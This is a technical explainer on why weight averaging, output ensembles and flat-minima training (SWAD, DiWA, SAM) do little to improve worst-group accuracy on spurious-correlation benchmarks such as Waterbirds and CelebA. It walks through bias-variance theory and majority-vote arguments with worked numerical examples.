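# Why weight averaging, ensembles and flat minima do little against spurious correlations

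## Background: shortcuts, worst-group accuracy and the methods in question

A spurious correlation is a link between a property of the input and the label that holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. For example, if most waterbirds in a training set appear over water, a classifier can score well at separating them from landbirds by detecting the water. It will then probably misclassify a gull in a forest as a landbird. These failures are easy to miss because they occur on examples that are rare in the training data and often in the test data too, so they barely affect overall accuracy.

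Several well-known techniques make classifiers more accurate on data that differ from the training data. Engineers can train several networks and average their outputs, or average the networks' parameters into a single network. They can also change the training procedure so that it ends in a flat region of the loss, where small changes to the parameters barely increase the loss. On the usual benchmarks, these techniques have raised average accuracy by a few percentage points. Average accuracy does not show whether they also help on the rare examples where the shortcut fails.

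### Waterbirds and CelebA

Two image datasets recur throughout this research. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the first, an artificial dataset called Waterbirds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses, gulls and mallards, are labelled "waterbird", and all other species are labelled "landbird". The water backgrounds show ocean or lake, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water backgrounds and 95% of landbirds on land backgrounds. The remaining 5% of each appear on the opposite background.

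The bird is the core feature here because it defines the label. The background is a shortcut feature, which many papers call a spurious feature. It correlates with the label in the training data but has no part in defining it. A group is all the examples that share a label and a value of the shortcut feature, so two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. *Just Train Twice*, a 2021 paper on helping minority groups without labelling groups in the training data, counts waterbirds on land and landbirds on water as the minority groups. In both, the background is the one that usually goes with the other label.

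CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits, and nobody staged its correlation. The task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and the shortcut feature is gender. *Mind the GAP* (2024), a paper on robustness to changes in the mix of groups, lists the size of every group in both datasets:

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 |
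| Waterbirds: landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds: waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| Waterbirds: waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |
| CelebA: non-blond woman | 71,629 | 44.0% | 9,767 |
| CelebA: non-blond man | 66,874 | 41.1% | 7,535 |
| CelebA: blond woman | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,480 |
| CelebA: blond man | 1,387 | 0.9% | 180 |

The counts add up to the totals that Sagawa and colleagues give (4,795 training images for Waterbirds and 162,770 for CelebA), and the sizes of the smallest groups also match.

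The two shortcuts differ in strength. In Waterbirds, a rule that used only the background would label 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly, or 95%. The same rule would be right half the time on the test set, where each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. In CelebA, about 15% of the training images show blond hair. The share is only 2% among men, so a male face is strong evidence against blond hair. It is 24% among women, so a female face is weak evidence for blond hair, and other hair is still about three times as likely. Blond men are therefore the only real minority group.

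### How an average hides a failing group

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). It looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimize the average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $f(x;\theta)$ is the network's output for the input $x$, and $\ell$ measures how far that output is from the label $y$. Every example has the same weight, so a group has influence in proportion to its size. Worst-group accuracy ignores size. It is the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst:

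$$\text{Acc}_{\text{wg}}(\theta) = \min_{g}\ \Pr\big(\text{prediction} = y \mid \text{group } g\big)$$

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) express worst-group accuracy as an error rate, the highest over all pairs of label and shortcut value.

To see how far apart the two measures can drift, take a made-up classifier for Waterbirds that gets 99% of landbirds on land, 80% of landbirds on water, 60% of waterbirds on land and 96% of waterbirds on water. Weighted by the training shares, its average accuracy is

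$$0.730 \times 99 + 0.038 \times 80 + 0.012 \times 60 + 0.220 \times 96 \approx 97.2$$

A reader who saw only the 97% would wrongly think the problem was nearly solved. Raising accuracy on waterbirds on land by ten points, a large gain, would raise the average by only 0.12 points. One extra point on landbirds on land would raise it by 0.73 points, about six times as much. A method can therefore raise the average without helping the smallest group, or even while harming it.

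The invented numbers are close to real ones. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer image network, with ordinary training. It reached 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA. On the *training* images, though, worst-group accuracy was 100% for Waterbirds and 99.9% for CelebA. The networks trained on Waterbirds had fitted all 56 waterbirds on land, but in a way that did not carry over to new ones, which the 2020 paper informally calls memorizing.

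Ordinary training still produces models that are much less accurate on their worst group than on average. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026), a paper on adding generated images to rare groups, reports that ordinary training reaches 73.2% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 44.6% on CelebA, compared with average accuracies of 90.8% and 95.5%.

All of these figures need some care, because average accuracy depends on how the groups are weighted. The Waterbirds test set contains many more minority images than the training set, so Sagawa and colleagues computed accuracy for each group and then weighted the groups by their training shares. If they had counted correct answers on the test set instead, the same predictions from the made-up classifier above would score 87% rather than 97%. This choice may explain part of the gap between the 97.3% from 2019 and the 90.8% from 2026.

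The worst-group accuracy of ordinary training also varies widely with the training settings. In the 2019 experiments on Waterbirds, it was 21.3% with a much stronger penalty on large parameters and 6.7% after a single pass through the training data, while average accuracy was still 95.7% and 93.8%, respectively. Ordinary training on Waterbirds can therefore get anywhere from 7% to 73% on the worst group, so a gain over it means little unless one knows which version was the baseline.

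Sampling noise also affects worst-group accuracy. CelebA has 180 blond men in its test set, so a two-point difference in worst-group accuracy is about four photographs. At 45% accuracy, the standard error from group size alone is 3.7 points. For the 642 waterbirds on land, at 60% accuracy, it is 1.9 points.

Some methods target the worst group directly. Group DRO gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss, and last-layer retraining refits only the final linear layer, usually on balanced groups. The methods below were built for a different purpose.

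### Averaging outputs and averaging weights

An output ensemble consists of $M$ networks with parameters $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_M$, usually from separate training runs. Each network processes the input, and the ensemble averages the results:

$$f_{\text{ENS}}(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} f(x;\theta_m)$$

The networks differ because training is random. The order of the examples changes from run to run, and the starting point and settings may change too. Where the networks make different mistakes, averaging their predictions can cancel some of them. An ensemble requires $M$ training runs, and every prediction requires $M$ passes through a network. *High-Rate Mixout* (Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) points out that these repeated passes make ensembles impractical for much real-world use.

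Weight averaging moves the average inside the network. It averages the parameters first and then runs one network:

$$f_{\text{WA}}(x) = f\Big(x;\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\theta_m\Big)$$

A network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, so averaging the weights of two good networks can easily produce a useless one. Averaging works when the networks lie close together in parameter space or are connected by a straight path of low loss, which tends to be the case if they all start from the same pretrained network. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, show that for nearby parameters the weight average gives almost the same outputs as the ensemble, but needs only as much compute at inference as a single model.

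The parameters to average can come from one training run. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) takes $K$ snapshots, or checkpoints, at spaced moments $t_1, \dots, t_K$ late in training:

$$\theta_{\text{SWA}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta_{t_k}$$

Its attraction is the price: Huang, Flinth and Gerken (2026), in *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging*, study it as a way to get some of the effect of an ensemble without repeating the training. An exponential moving average is the running version. After each training step $t$ it mixes a little of the newest parameters into the average so far:

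$$\bar\theta_t = \beta\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\theta_t$$

With $\beta = 0.99$, a common setting, each new step has a weight of 1%. The technique is also used outside image classification. *EMAgnet* (2026), a paper on training game-playing agents, lists uses in reinforcement learning, including training language models from human feedback.

SWAD, short for stochastic weight averaging densely, is the variant with the best-known record on new domains. Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021), in *SWAD*, average the parameters after *every* training step between a start $t_s$ and an end $t_e$:

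$$\theta_{\text{SWAD}} = \frac{1}{t_e - t_s + 1}\sum_{i=t_s}^{t_e}\theta_i$$

The validation loss determines when averaging starts and stops. Averaging starts when the loss reaches a low that the next two checks don't beat. It stops once the loss has stayed above a threshold for six checks in a row, with the threshold set at 1.2 or 1.3 times the mean validation loss around the starting point. This rule is meant to include as many points as possible from the bottom of one valley and exclude those reached after the network begins to overfit.

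The other option is to average across runs. A model soup averages networks that come from several fine-tuning runs. Diverse weight averaging (DiWA), the method of Ramé and colleagues, does this deliberately with runs that differ in learning rate, data augmentation, length of training and other settings, all from one shared starting point $\theta_0$:

$$\theta_{\text{DiWA}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\theta_m, \qquad \theta_m = \text{FineTune}(\theta_0, h_m)$$

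Here $h_m$ stands for the settings of run $m$, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of runs in the average. The simple version averages every run. The selective version ranks the runs by validation accuracy and goes down the list, keeping a run only if adding it does not lower the validation accuracy of the average. DiWA averages separate runs on the reasoning that snapshots from a single run are too similar for averaging them to give the full possible gain.

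Many image networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale the signal using running statistics collected during training. When networks are averaged, these statistics come from the individual networks and may not suit the averaged one. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) compares two copies of the same averaged network on OfficeHome, a dataset of everyday objects in four visual styles. Accuracy was 62.62% with recomputed statistics and 48.36% without. A poor result for weight averaging may therefore come from unsuitable statistics rather than from the averaging itself.

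### Training for flatness

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) involves no averaging. It changes what the training procedure minimizes. Write $L(\theta)$ for the average training loss. SAM looks for parameters whose whole neighbourhood, out to a radius $\rho$, has a low loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|_2 \le \rho} L(\theta + \epsilon)$$

Solving the inner maximization exactly would be too slow, so each training step approximates it. The step computes the gradient, moves the parameters a distance $\rho$ uphill along it, computes a second gradient there, and uses that second gradient to update the original parameters. This takes about twice the computation of an ordinary step. Cha and colleagues used $\rho = 0.05$ in their comparison.

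SAM and SWAD are both based on the hope that if the training loss stays low when the parameters shift a little, it will also stay low when the data shift a little. SAM explicitly optimizes for flat regions, whereas weight averaging reaches them as a by-product. None of the formulas above includes the group or the shortcut feature, so any effect these methods have on a minority group is indirect.

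### The success on DomainBed

The evidence for averaging comes largely from DomainBed, a benchmark for domain generalization. In domain generalization, a model trains on several domains and has to do well on one it has never seen. PACS, one of the DomainBed datasets, contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same classes of object. A researcher trains on three of these styles, tests on the fourth, repeats this for each style and averages the four accuracies.

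Cha and colleagues ran the flatness-seeking methods on five DomainBed datasets. Accuracies are in percent:

| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 | 77.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 63.3 |
| SAM | 85.8 | 79.4 | 69.6 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 64.5 |
| SWA, constant learning rate | 86.9 | 76.6 | 69.3 | 49.2 | 45.9 | 65.6 |
| SWAD | 88.1 | 79.1 | 70.6 | 50.0 | 46.5 | 66.9 |

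SWAD raised the average from 63.3% to 66.9%, with a gain on every dataset. That is a good result in a field where many elaborate methods had failed to beat ordinary training (ERM). SAM's gain was smaller and less even, and it did worse than ERM on TerraIncognita, a dataset of wildlife photographs from camera traps at different sites. Within PACS, SWAD gained 4.6 points when the unseen domain was art paintings but only 0.1 when it was photographs, where ERM already reached 97.2%.

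It is less certain how much of the 3.6-point gain comes from averaging. When Cha and colleagues tuned ordinary training with their own search over settings, its average rose to 64.2%, which cuts the gain to 2.7 points. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports newer baseline runs of 67.1% on OfficeHome and 49.0% on TerraIncognita. SWAD's published scores are 3.5 points higher than these on OfficeHome and 1 point higher on TerraIncognita.

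SWAD is still competitive. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (Yeom, Chae and colleagues, 2026) compares methods on four of the datasets, excluding DomainNet, and lists ordinary training at 68.9%, SWAD at 72.0% and its own method at 73.0%. The SWAD scores are identical to those from 2021, so the table is evidence that a five-year-old result still ranks near the top, but it is not a new test of SWAD.

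New tests have given similar results. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues combined 18 networks at a time, either as an output ensemble or by DiWA, and found that both outperformed ordinary training on the DomainBed datasets. In the OfficeHome experiment in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, averaging checkpoints taken every 100 training steps also beat picking the single checkpoint with the best accuracy on the training domains. The paper warns that this comparison does not isolate the benefit of averaging, because the batch-normalization statistics were also recomputed.

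### Three kinds of shift

None of the DomainBed scores is a worst-group accuracy, and the benchmark mostly tests a different kind of shift from the one in Waterbirds. Following earlier work, Ramé and colleagues distinguish two ways test data can differ from training data. Diversity shift is a change in which inputs occur, $p_{\text{train}}(x) \neq p_{\text{test}}(x)$. The standard example is a model trained on photographs and tested on sketches. Correlation shift is a change in how the input relates to the label, $p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) \neq p_{\text{test}}(y \mid x)$. Their example is ColoredMNIST, a set of artificially coloured handwritten digits in which the link between colour and label is reversed at test time.

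Subpopulation shift is narrower than either. The data are a mixture of groups, and only the proportions change:

$$p(x,y) = \sum_{g} q_g\, P_g(x,y)$$

The distribution $P_g$ within each group stays the same between training and test, but the group shares $q_g$ change. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) describes Waterbirds as a benchmark for this kind of shift. Waterbirds on land go from 1.2% of the training set to 11.1% of the test set, and landbirds on water from 3.8% to 38.9%. Every group in the test set also appears in the training set, though there are only 56 training images of waterbirds on land.

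The label of a given image never changes either. A mallard in front of bamboo is a waterbird in both training and testing. But the relation between background and label does change, since 85% of the training images with a water background show a waterbird, against 22% of the test images with one. Some papers call this a correlation shift. For the whole image, which is what $x$ stands for in the formula, there is no correlation shift, because the bird determines the label in both sets. In ColoredMNIST, $p(y \mid x)$ does change. Some of its labels were flipped at random, so the shape of the digit doesn't fully determine the label, and the colour carries additional information. A theorem about correlation shift in the strict sense of a change in $p(y \mid x)$ therefore doesn't automatically apply to Waterbirds.

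## Theory of averaging: it reduces variance and leaves shared error

The best-developed theorem about averaging and correlation shift comes from Ramé and colleagues, who introduced DiWA. It is part of a wider account of when averaging helps, which splits a network's expected error into parts and tracks how each part changes as more networks are averaged. Some parts shrink, but the error that all the networks share stays the same size. If every network relies on the same shortcut, that shared error may be most of the error on a minority group.

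### From one network to many

Suppose engineers train the same architecture many times. The runs can differ in their training data, the order of the examples, the learning rate and so on. Each run therefore ends with different parameters $\theta$ and gives a somewhat different output $f(x;\theta)$ for the same input. Let $\bar f(x)$ be the output averaged over all the runs that could have happened. For an input with label $y$, the miss of any single run has two parts:

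$$y - f(x;\theta) = \big(y-\bar f(x)\big) + \big(\bar f(x)-f(x;\theta)\big)$$

Ramé and colleagues measure loss by squared error. Squaring the right-hand side and averaging over runs produces a cross term, but this vanishes because the second bracket averages to zero. That leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-f(x;\theta))^2\big] = \underbrace{(y-\bar f(x))^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x;\theta)-\bar f(x))^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}$$

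Suppose waterbirds are labeled 1 and landbirds 0. If every run gives a particular gull in a forest a score near 0.4, nearly all the error is bias. If the scores instead vary widely between runs but average close to 1, most of the error is variance.

Now take an output ensemble of $M$ networks, all from the same distribution of runs. The average of $M$ outputs has the same expected value as a single output, so the bias doesn't change. For the variance, write $e_m = f(x;\theta_m)-\bar f(x)$ for the deviation of network $m$. Squaring the average deviation gives $M$ squares and $M(M-1)$ products of two different deviations:

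$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} e_m\Big)^2\Big] = \frac{1}{M}\,\text{var}(x) + \frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{cov}(x)$$

Here $\text{cov}(x)$ is the covariance, the expected product of the deviations of two networks in the same ensemble. It is zero if the networks deviate independently and equals the variance if they all give the same output.

With $M=20$, a variance of 0.09 and a covariance of 0.01, the ensemble's variance is $0.09/20 + 0.95\times 0.01 = 0.014$. On an input where the squared bias is 0.01, the expected error falls from 0.10 for a single network to 0.024 for the ensemble. Where the squared bias is 0.36, it falls from 0.45 to 0.374. The absolute reduction is 0.076 in both cases, but that is 76% of the error in the first and 17% in the second. If the first input is typical of a majority group and the second of a minority group, the gap between the groups is 0.35 both before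 and after averaging. More networks would hardly help, since even an infinite ensemble would have errors of 0.02 and 0.37.

### Where the covariance comes from

Most ensembles train all their networks on one dataset, and this alone gives them some covariance. If the runs choose everything else independently, the covariance is exactly the variance due to the choice of dataset $D$:

$$\text{cov}(x) = \text{Var}_{D}\big(\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(x;D,c)]\big)$$

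where $c$ stands for all the other choices in a run. In Waterbirds, a different set of 56 waterbirds on land would have led to somewhat different networks, but every member of an ensemble learns from the same 56 and inherits whatever is unusual about them. Retraining with new random seeds doesn't remove that error.

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, similarly split unfairness between groups of people into bias, variance and noise. They recommend collecting more data where the unfairness comes from samples that are too small. The covariance formula gives a reason to prefer this to an ensemble, because more images of the rare group would reduce part of the error that all the members share.

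Snapshots from one training run have even more in common, because they also share the starting point, the settings and most of the training. If the covariance in the example above were 0.08 instead of 0.01, averaging 20 networks would lower the error on the easy input only from 0.10 to 0.0905. *There Are Many Consistent Explanations of Unlabeled Data* (2018), a paper on learning from partly unlabelled data, reports a gain of only 0.9 percentage points from averaging the outputs of two snapshots, and suggests that the gain may have been small because both came from the same run. Ramé and colleagues found that networks from separate runs made more varied mistakes than snapshots did, and that adding them improved the weight average more than adding snapshots.

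### Why averaging weights is nearly the same

The derivation so far covers output ensembles. To extend it to weight averaging, let $\theta_{\text{WA}}$ be the averaged parameters and $\delta_m = \theta_m - \theta_{\text{WA}}$ the distance of network $m$ from them. For a small $\delta_m$, the network's output is close to a straight-line approximation:

$$f(x;\theta_m) = f(x;\theta_{\text{WA}}) + \nabla f(x;\theta_{\text{WA}})^{\top}\delta_m + O(\|\delta_m\|^2)$$

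Averaging this over the $M$ networks gives the ensemble's output on the left. On the right, the middle term disappears, because deviations from an average always add up to zero. So

$$f_{\text{ENS}}(x) = f_{\text{WA}}(x) + O(\Delta^2), \qquad \Delta = \max_m \|\delta_m\|$$

The two predictors differ only by terms that depend on the square of the distance. Putting this into the ensemble's error gives the full decomposition of Ramé and colleagues:

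$$\mathbb{E}[\text{error of WA}] = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_T}\Big[\text{bias}^2(x,y) + \frac{1}{M}\text{var}(x) + \frac{M-1}{M}\text{cov}(x)\Big] + O(\bar\Delta^2)$$

Here $p_T$ is the distribution of the test data, and the last term, called locality, is the expected squared distance between the networks and their average. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the covariance cannot exceed the variance, so apart from the locality term, the expected squared error of a weight average is never higher than that of its typical member.

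The proof requires all the networks to come from the same distribution. Ramé and colleagues extend it to snapshots, which differ in how much training they have had, by numbering them in random order. This makes their distributions identical and doesn't change the average.

The locality term matters a lot in practice. Ramé and colleagues measured accuracy on the art images of OfficeHome after training on the other three styles. A single ordinary network reached 62.9%. Averaging the weights of 20 runs with the same starting point and similar settings gave 67.3%, and averaging their outputs gave 66.1%. When each run started from a different random final layer, weight averaging fell to 65.0% and output averaging rose to 67.5%. With widely different settings, output averaging gave 64.3% and weight averaging gave 56.6%, which is worse than the single network.

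Weight averaging therefore limits how different the averaged networks can be. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) likewise starts all its reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training, from one pretrained model so that their weights can be averaged. But a shared start may make the networks more likely to learn the same shortcut. Output ensembles can combine networks that have much less in common.

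### Bias, variance and the two kinds of shift

The decomposition holds for any test distribution, but Ramé and colleagues need stronger assumptions to link its terms to kinds of distribution shift.

Proposition 2 is about bias. Let $f_S$ be the true labelling rule in the training domain and $f_T$ the rule in the test domain. The main assumption is a small "IID bias", meaning that the average network is almost right on new inputs from the training distribution. Formally, $|f_S(x)-\bar f(x)| \le \epsilon$ for *every* input that the training distribution can produce. If the two rules also differ by no more than a bounded amount, then

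$$\mathbb{E}[\text{bias}^2] = \int_{\text{seen}} (f_T-f_S)^2\, p_T\,dx + \int_{\text{unseen}} (f_T-\bar f)^2\, p_T\,dx + O(\epsilon)$$

The first integral covers test inputs that could also have occurred in training. It measures how much the labelling rule differs between training and test, which is correlation shift. The second covers inputs that could not have occurred in training, which Ramé and colleagues call support mismatch. Averaging does not change $\bar f$, so it cannot reduce either integral. Ramé and colleagues conclude that weight averaging fails under correlation shift, and their results on ColoredMNIST support this.

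Proposition 3 is about variance, and its assumptions are further from practice. The network has to be in the "kernel regime", where a very wide network behaves like a simpler model that predicts from a fixed measure of similarity $K(x,x')$ between inputs. The training set, the test set and the starting point are all fixed. Every training input has the same similarity $\lambda_S$ to itself and almost none to any other training input. With that last similarity set to exactly zero, the variance at a test input is

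$$\text{var}(x) = K(x,x) - \frac{1}{\lambda_S}\sum_{x_S} K(x,x_S)^2$$

The sum runs over the training inputs, and each one that resembles $x$ lowers the variance. For example, let $K(x,x)=\lambda_S=1$. If a test image has a similarity of 0.1 to 50 training images and none to the rest, its variance is 0.5. With only five such training images, it is 0.95. Averaged over the test set, the formula becomes

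$$\mathbb{E}[\text{var}] = \frac{n_S}{2\lambda_S}\,\text{MMD}^2 + \lambda_T - \frac{n_S}{2\lambda_S}\,\beta_T + O(\epsilon)$$

Here $n_S$ is the number of training inputs, and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the distance between the training and test inputs. The quantities $\lambda_T$ and $\beta_T$ describe similarities within the test set. For a given test set, variance thus grows with this distance, that is, with diversity shift. This fits the success of averaging on DomainBed, where earlier work found that diversity shift dominates.

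The proof takes its variance from the formula for a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model, rather than from differences between real training runs. It also assumes that training images barely resemble one another, which is hard to accept for Waterbirds, where thousands of images share a few kinds of background. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that trained networks tend to have blocks of similar examples and sketch an extension to that case, but they leave the full proof to future work. Proposition 3 is more convincing as an explanation of why networks disagree on unfamiliar inputs than as a way to calculate how much they disagree.

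### How the theory fits Waterbirds

In Waterbirds, the labelling rule and the set of groups stay the same between training and testing, so correlation shift and support mismatch are both zero. If the assumption of Proposition 2 held, almost no bias would be left, so every serious error on waterbirds on land would come from variance, and averaging could remove the part of that variance the networks did not share.

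The weak point is the assumption, which Ramé and colleagues defend for large networks trained on large datasets that represent the training domain well. It has to hold for every possible input, including those from the smallest group in Waterbirds, even though it might seem reasonable for the dataset as a whole. The perfect training accuracy that Sagawa and colleagues measured doesn't show that it holds, because bias concerns predictions on new images.

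Proposition 4 drops the assumption. It adds two terms to the bias. One is an interaction between the IID bias and correlation shift, which is zero here because the labelling rule stays the same. The other is the "weighted IID bias", the only term left for Waterbirds:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{bias}^2] = \int (f_S-\bar f)^2\, p_T\,dx = \sum_g q_g\, b_g^2$$

The second form splits the integral by group, where $q_g$ is the group's share of the test set and $b_g^2$ is the average squared bias within that group. Suppose that $b_g^2$ is 0.01 in the two majority groups and 0.36 in the two minority groups. Minority groups make up 5% of the training set, so with the training shares the total is $0.95\times 0.01+0.05\times 0.36=0.0275$. They make up half the test set, where the total is 0.185, nearly seven times as much. The average network is the same in both cases, but the test set gives more weight to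 the groups where its bias is larger.

How much averaging helps the worst group depends on whether the group's error is mostly bias or mostly variance, which Proposition 4 does not determine. The variance formula, which contains the inputs but not their labels, suggests how a shortcut could determine it. For example, if the network's similarity measure depends mainly on the background, a gull in a bamboo forest resembles thousands of training images, nearly all of which show landbirds. The formula then gives a low variance, and the networks agree on the wrong label, "landbird". If similarity depends mainly on the bird, the closest training images are other waterbirds, most of them over water, and these move the networks' predictions towards the right label. A rare group can therefore have high or low variance, depending on which features determine similarity.

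### From squared error to accuracy

Worst-group accuracy depends on how many answers are right, and a lower squared error does not guarantee more right answers. In the earlier example, a squared bias of 0.36 means that the average score is off by 0.6, so an image with label 1 gets an average score of 0.4, below the usual cutoff of 0.5. If the scores of single networks follow a bell curve around 0.4 with a variance of 0.09, about 37% of networks still classify the image correctly. The scores of 20-network ensembles have a variance of only 0.014, and only about 20% of the ensembles classify it correctly. Averaging therefore lowers the squared error from 0.45 to 0.374 but also makes a correct answer less likely. Where the squared bias is 0.01, the average score is 0.9, and averaging raises the chance of a correct answer from 91% to almost 100%.

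Voting makes the same point with simpler arithmetic. Three networks each predict a class and the majority wins. If each is right on an example with probability $p$, independently of the others, the vote is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 3p^2-2p^3$$

A majority vote of three independent members is right 89.6% of the time if each member is right 80% of the time, but only 35.2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. This is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem, an 18th-century result that a majority of independent jurors becomes more reliable as the jury grows if each juror is right more than half the time, and less reliable if each is right less than half the time.

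A group's average accuracy is not enough to predict the result, because some examples in the group are harder than others. The last three rows of this table describe groups on which a single network is right 40% of the time:

| Chance that a member is right | One member | Three members | Very many members | Disagreement between two members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every example | 80% | 89.6% | 100% | 32% |
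| 40% on every example | 40% | 35.2% | 0% | 48% |
| 70% on half, 10% on the other half | 40% | 40.6% | 50% | 30% |
| 100% on two fifths, 0% on the rest | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0% |

In the third row, voting raises accuracy to 78.4% on the easier half and lowers it to 2.8% on the harder half, and the two changes almost cancel out. With very many members, the vote's accuracy approaches the share of examples that a member gets right more often than not. The second row has the most disagreement and the largest loss. Disagreement always lowers the squared error, but it raises accuracy only on examples that members get right more often than not.

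*When are ensembles really effective?* (Theisen, Kim and colleagues, 2023) shows that the error of a majority vote is at most twice the average error of its members, even if their errors are not independent. In a two-class task, the same limit applies to accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues measured a worst-group error of 40% on Waterbirds and 58.9% on CelebA with ordinary training. If these figures are typical of single networks, the worst-group error of a very large ensemble could be anywhere from 0% to 80% on Waterbirds and from about 18% to 100% on CelebA.

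To get a stronger guarantee, Theisen and colleagues introduce a condition that they call competence. Let $W$ be the share of members that are wrong on a randomly chosen example. An ensemble is competent if, for every $t$ between 0 and ½,

$$\Pr\big(W\in[t,\tfrac12)\big) \ \ge\ \Pr\big(W\in[\tfrac12,1-t]\big)$$

Roughly, an ensemble is competent if its majority is right by a given margin on more examples than it is wrong by a similar margin. Theisen and colleagues prove that voting never hurts a competent ensemble, and they found that the condition held in every task they checked. A later paper, *How many classifiers do we need?* (2024), describes simple cases in which the condition fails.

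However, the guarantee covers the whole set of examples, not each group within it. Suppose that minority examples make up 5% of the total, and that 20% of members are wrong on each majority example and 80% on each minority example. This ensemble is competent, and as it grows, its average accuracy rises from 77% to 95% while its accuracy on the minority group falls from 20% to zero.

Theisen and colleagues also relate the size of the gain to disagreement. They divide the reduction in error by the members' average error to get the ensemble improvement rate (EIR), and divide the disagreement between two members by the same average error to get the disagreement-error ratio (DER). With two classes, a competent ensemble satisfies

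$$\text{DER} \ \ge\ \text{EIR} \ \ge\ \text{DER}-1$$

Members that never disagree have a DER of zero and gain nothing from voting. The same disagreement can remove a smaller share of the error where the error is high. In a group with 10% error and 8% disagreement, voting could remove at most 80% of the error. In a group with 60% error and the same disagreement, it could remove at most 13%, assuming the ensemble is competent on that group at all. Theisen and colleagues found that ensembling brought smaller improvements for models that can fit their training data perfectly, as the Waterbirds networks of Sagawa and colleagues did.

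For predicted probabilities, the link between disagreement and gain is exact. *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) measures diversity as the log of the ensemble's probability for the true label, minus the members' average log-probability for that label. Averaged over a group, this is the group's gain in log-likelihood. On face images and chest X-rays, the paper links unequal gains to unequal diversity. But here too, log-likelihood can improve without any change in accuracy. If two networks in a two-class task give the true label probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4, the ensemble gives it 0.3. Its log-likelihood is better than the members' average, but its prediction is still wrong, as theirs were.

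### Do the networks share the shortcut?

So the theory predicts that averaging helps a minority group on examples where the networks disagree and more of them are right than wrong, but not where they all follow the shortcut. Two recent theories of group error help show when they are all likely to follow it. Both theories describe single classifiers, so applying them to ensembles is an extrapolation.

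*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) assumes that a strong shortcut offers an easy solution, which training finds early. The resulting classifier has an error rate of $\epsilon$ on the majority groups and $1-\epsilon$ on the minority groups. For Waterbirds, the paper sets $\epsilon=0.02$. Minority images then contribute $0.05\times 0.98=0.049$ to the overall error and majority images $0.95\times 0.02=0.019$, so 72% of all mistakes fall on 5% of the data. The paper's method uses this imbalance to find minority examples. Such classifiers would be close to the worst case for an ensemble. A majority vote of three would lower minority accuracy from 2% to about 0.1% if they made their exceptions to the shortcut independently, and would leave it at 2% if they all made the same exceptions. But the assumption describes an early stage of training. Finished networks often do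 far better on the minority groups, so at least some of them have learned more than the background.

*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) analyses a linear classifier at the end of training. Its inputs in each group follow a bell-shaped distribution, with a different mean $\mu^{(y,d)}$ for each combination of label $y$ and shortcut value $d$, and the same spread $\Sigma$ everywhere. When the shortcut almost always goes with the label, the error in a group is

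$$\Phi\left(-\frac{y\,\beta^{\top}\big(\mu^{(y,d)}-\mathbb{E}[x]\big)}{\|\beta\|_{\Sigma}}\right)$$

where $\beta$ contains the classifier's weights and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a simple case, take one core feature with a signal of strength 1 and one shortcut feature with a signal of strength 1.5, both with unit noise and equally common labels. Training weights each feature by its strength. The error comes to 3.6% in the majority groups, where the two signals add up, and 76% in the minority groups, where they conflict. If the signals were equally strong, minority accuracy would be 50%.

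This model has only one best set of weights, so every run that trains to the end on the same data arrives at the same classifier, whatever its random seed. Averaging these classifiers therefore changes nothing. Collecting more data in the same proportions wouldn't help either, since the formula already describes the solution for unlimited data. The 76% error is pure bias, as Ramé and colleagues use the term, and comes from the ordinary training objective.

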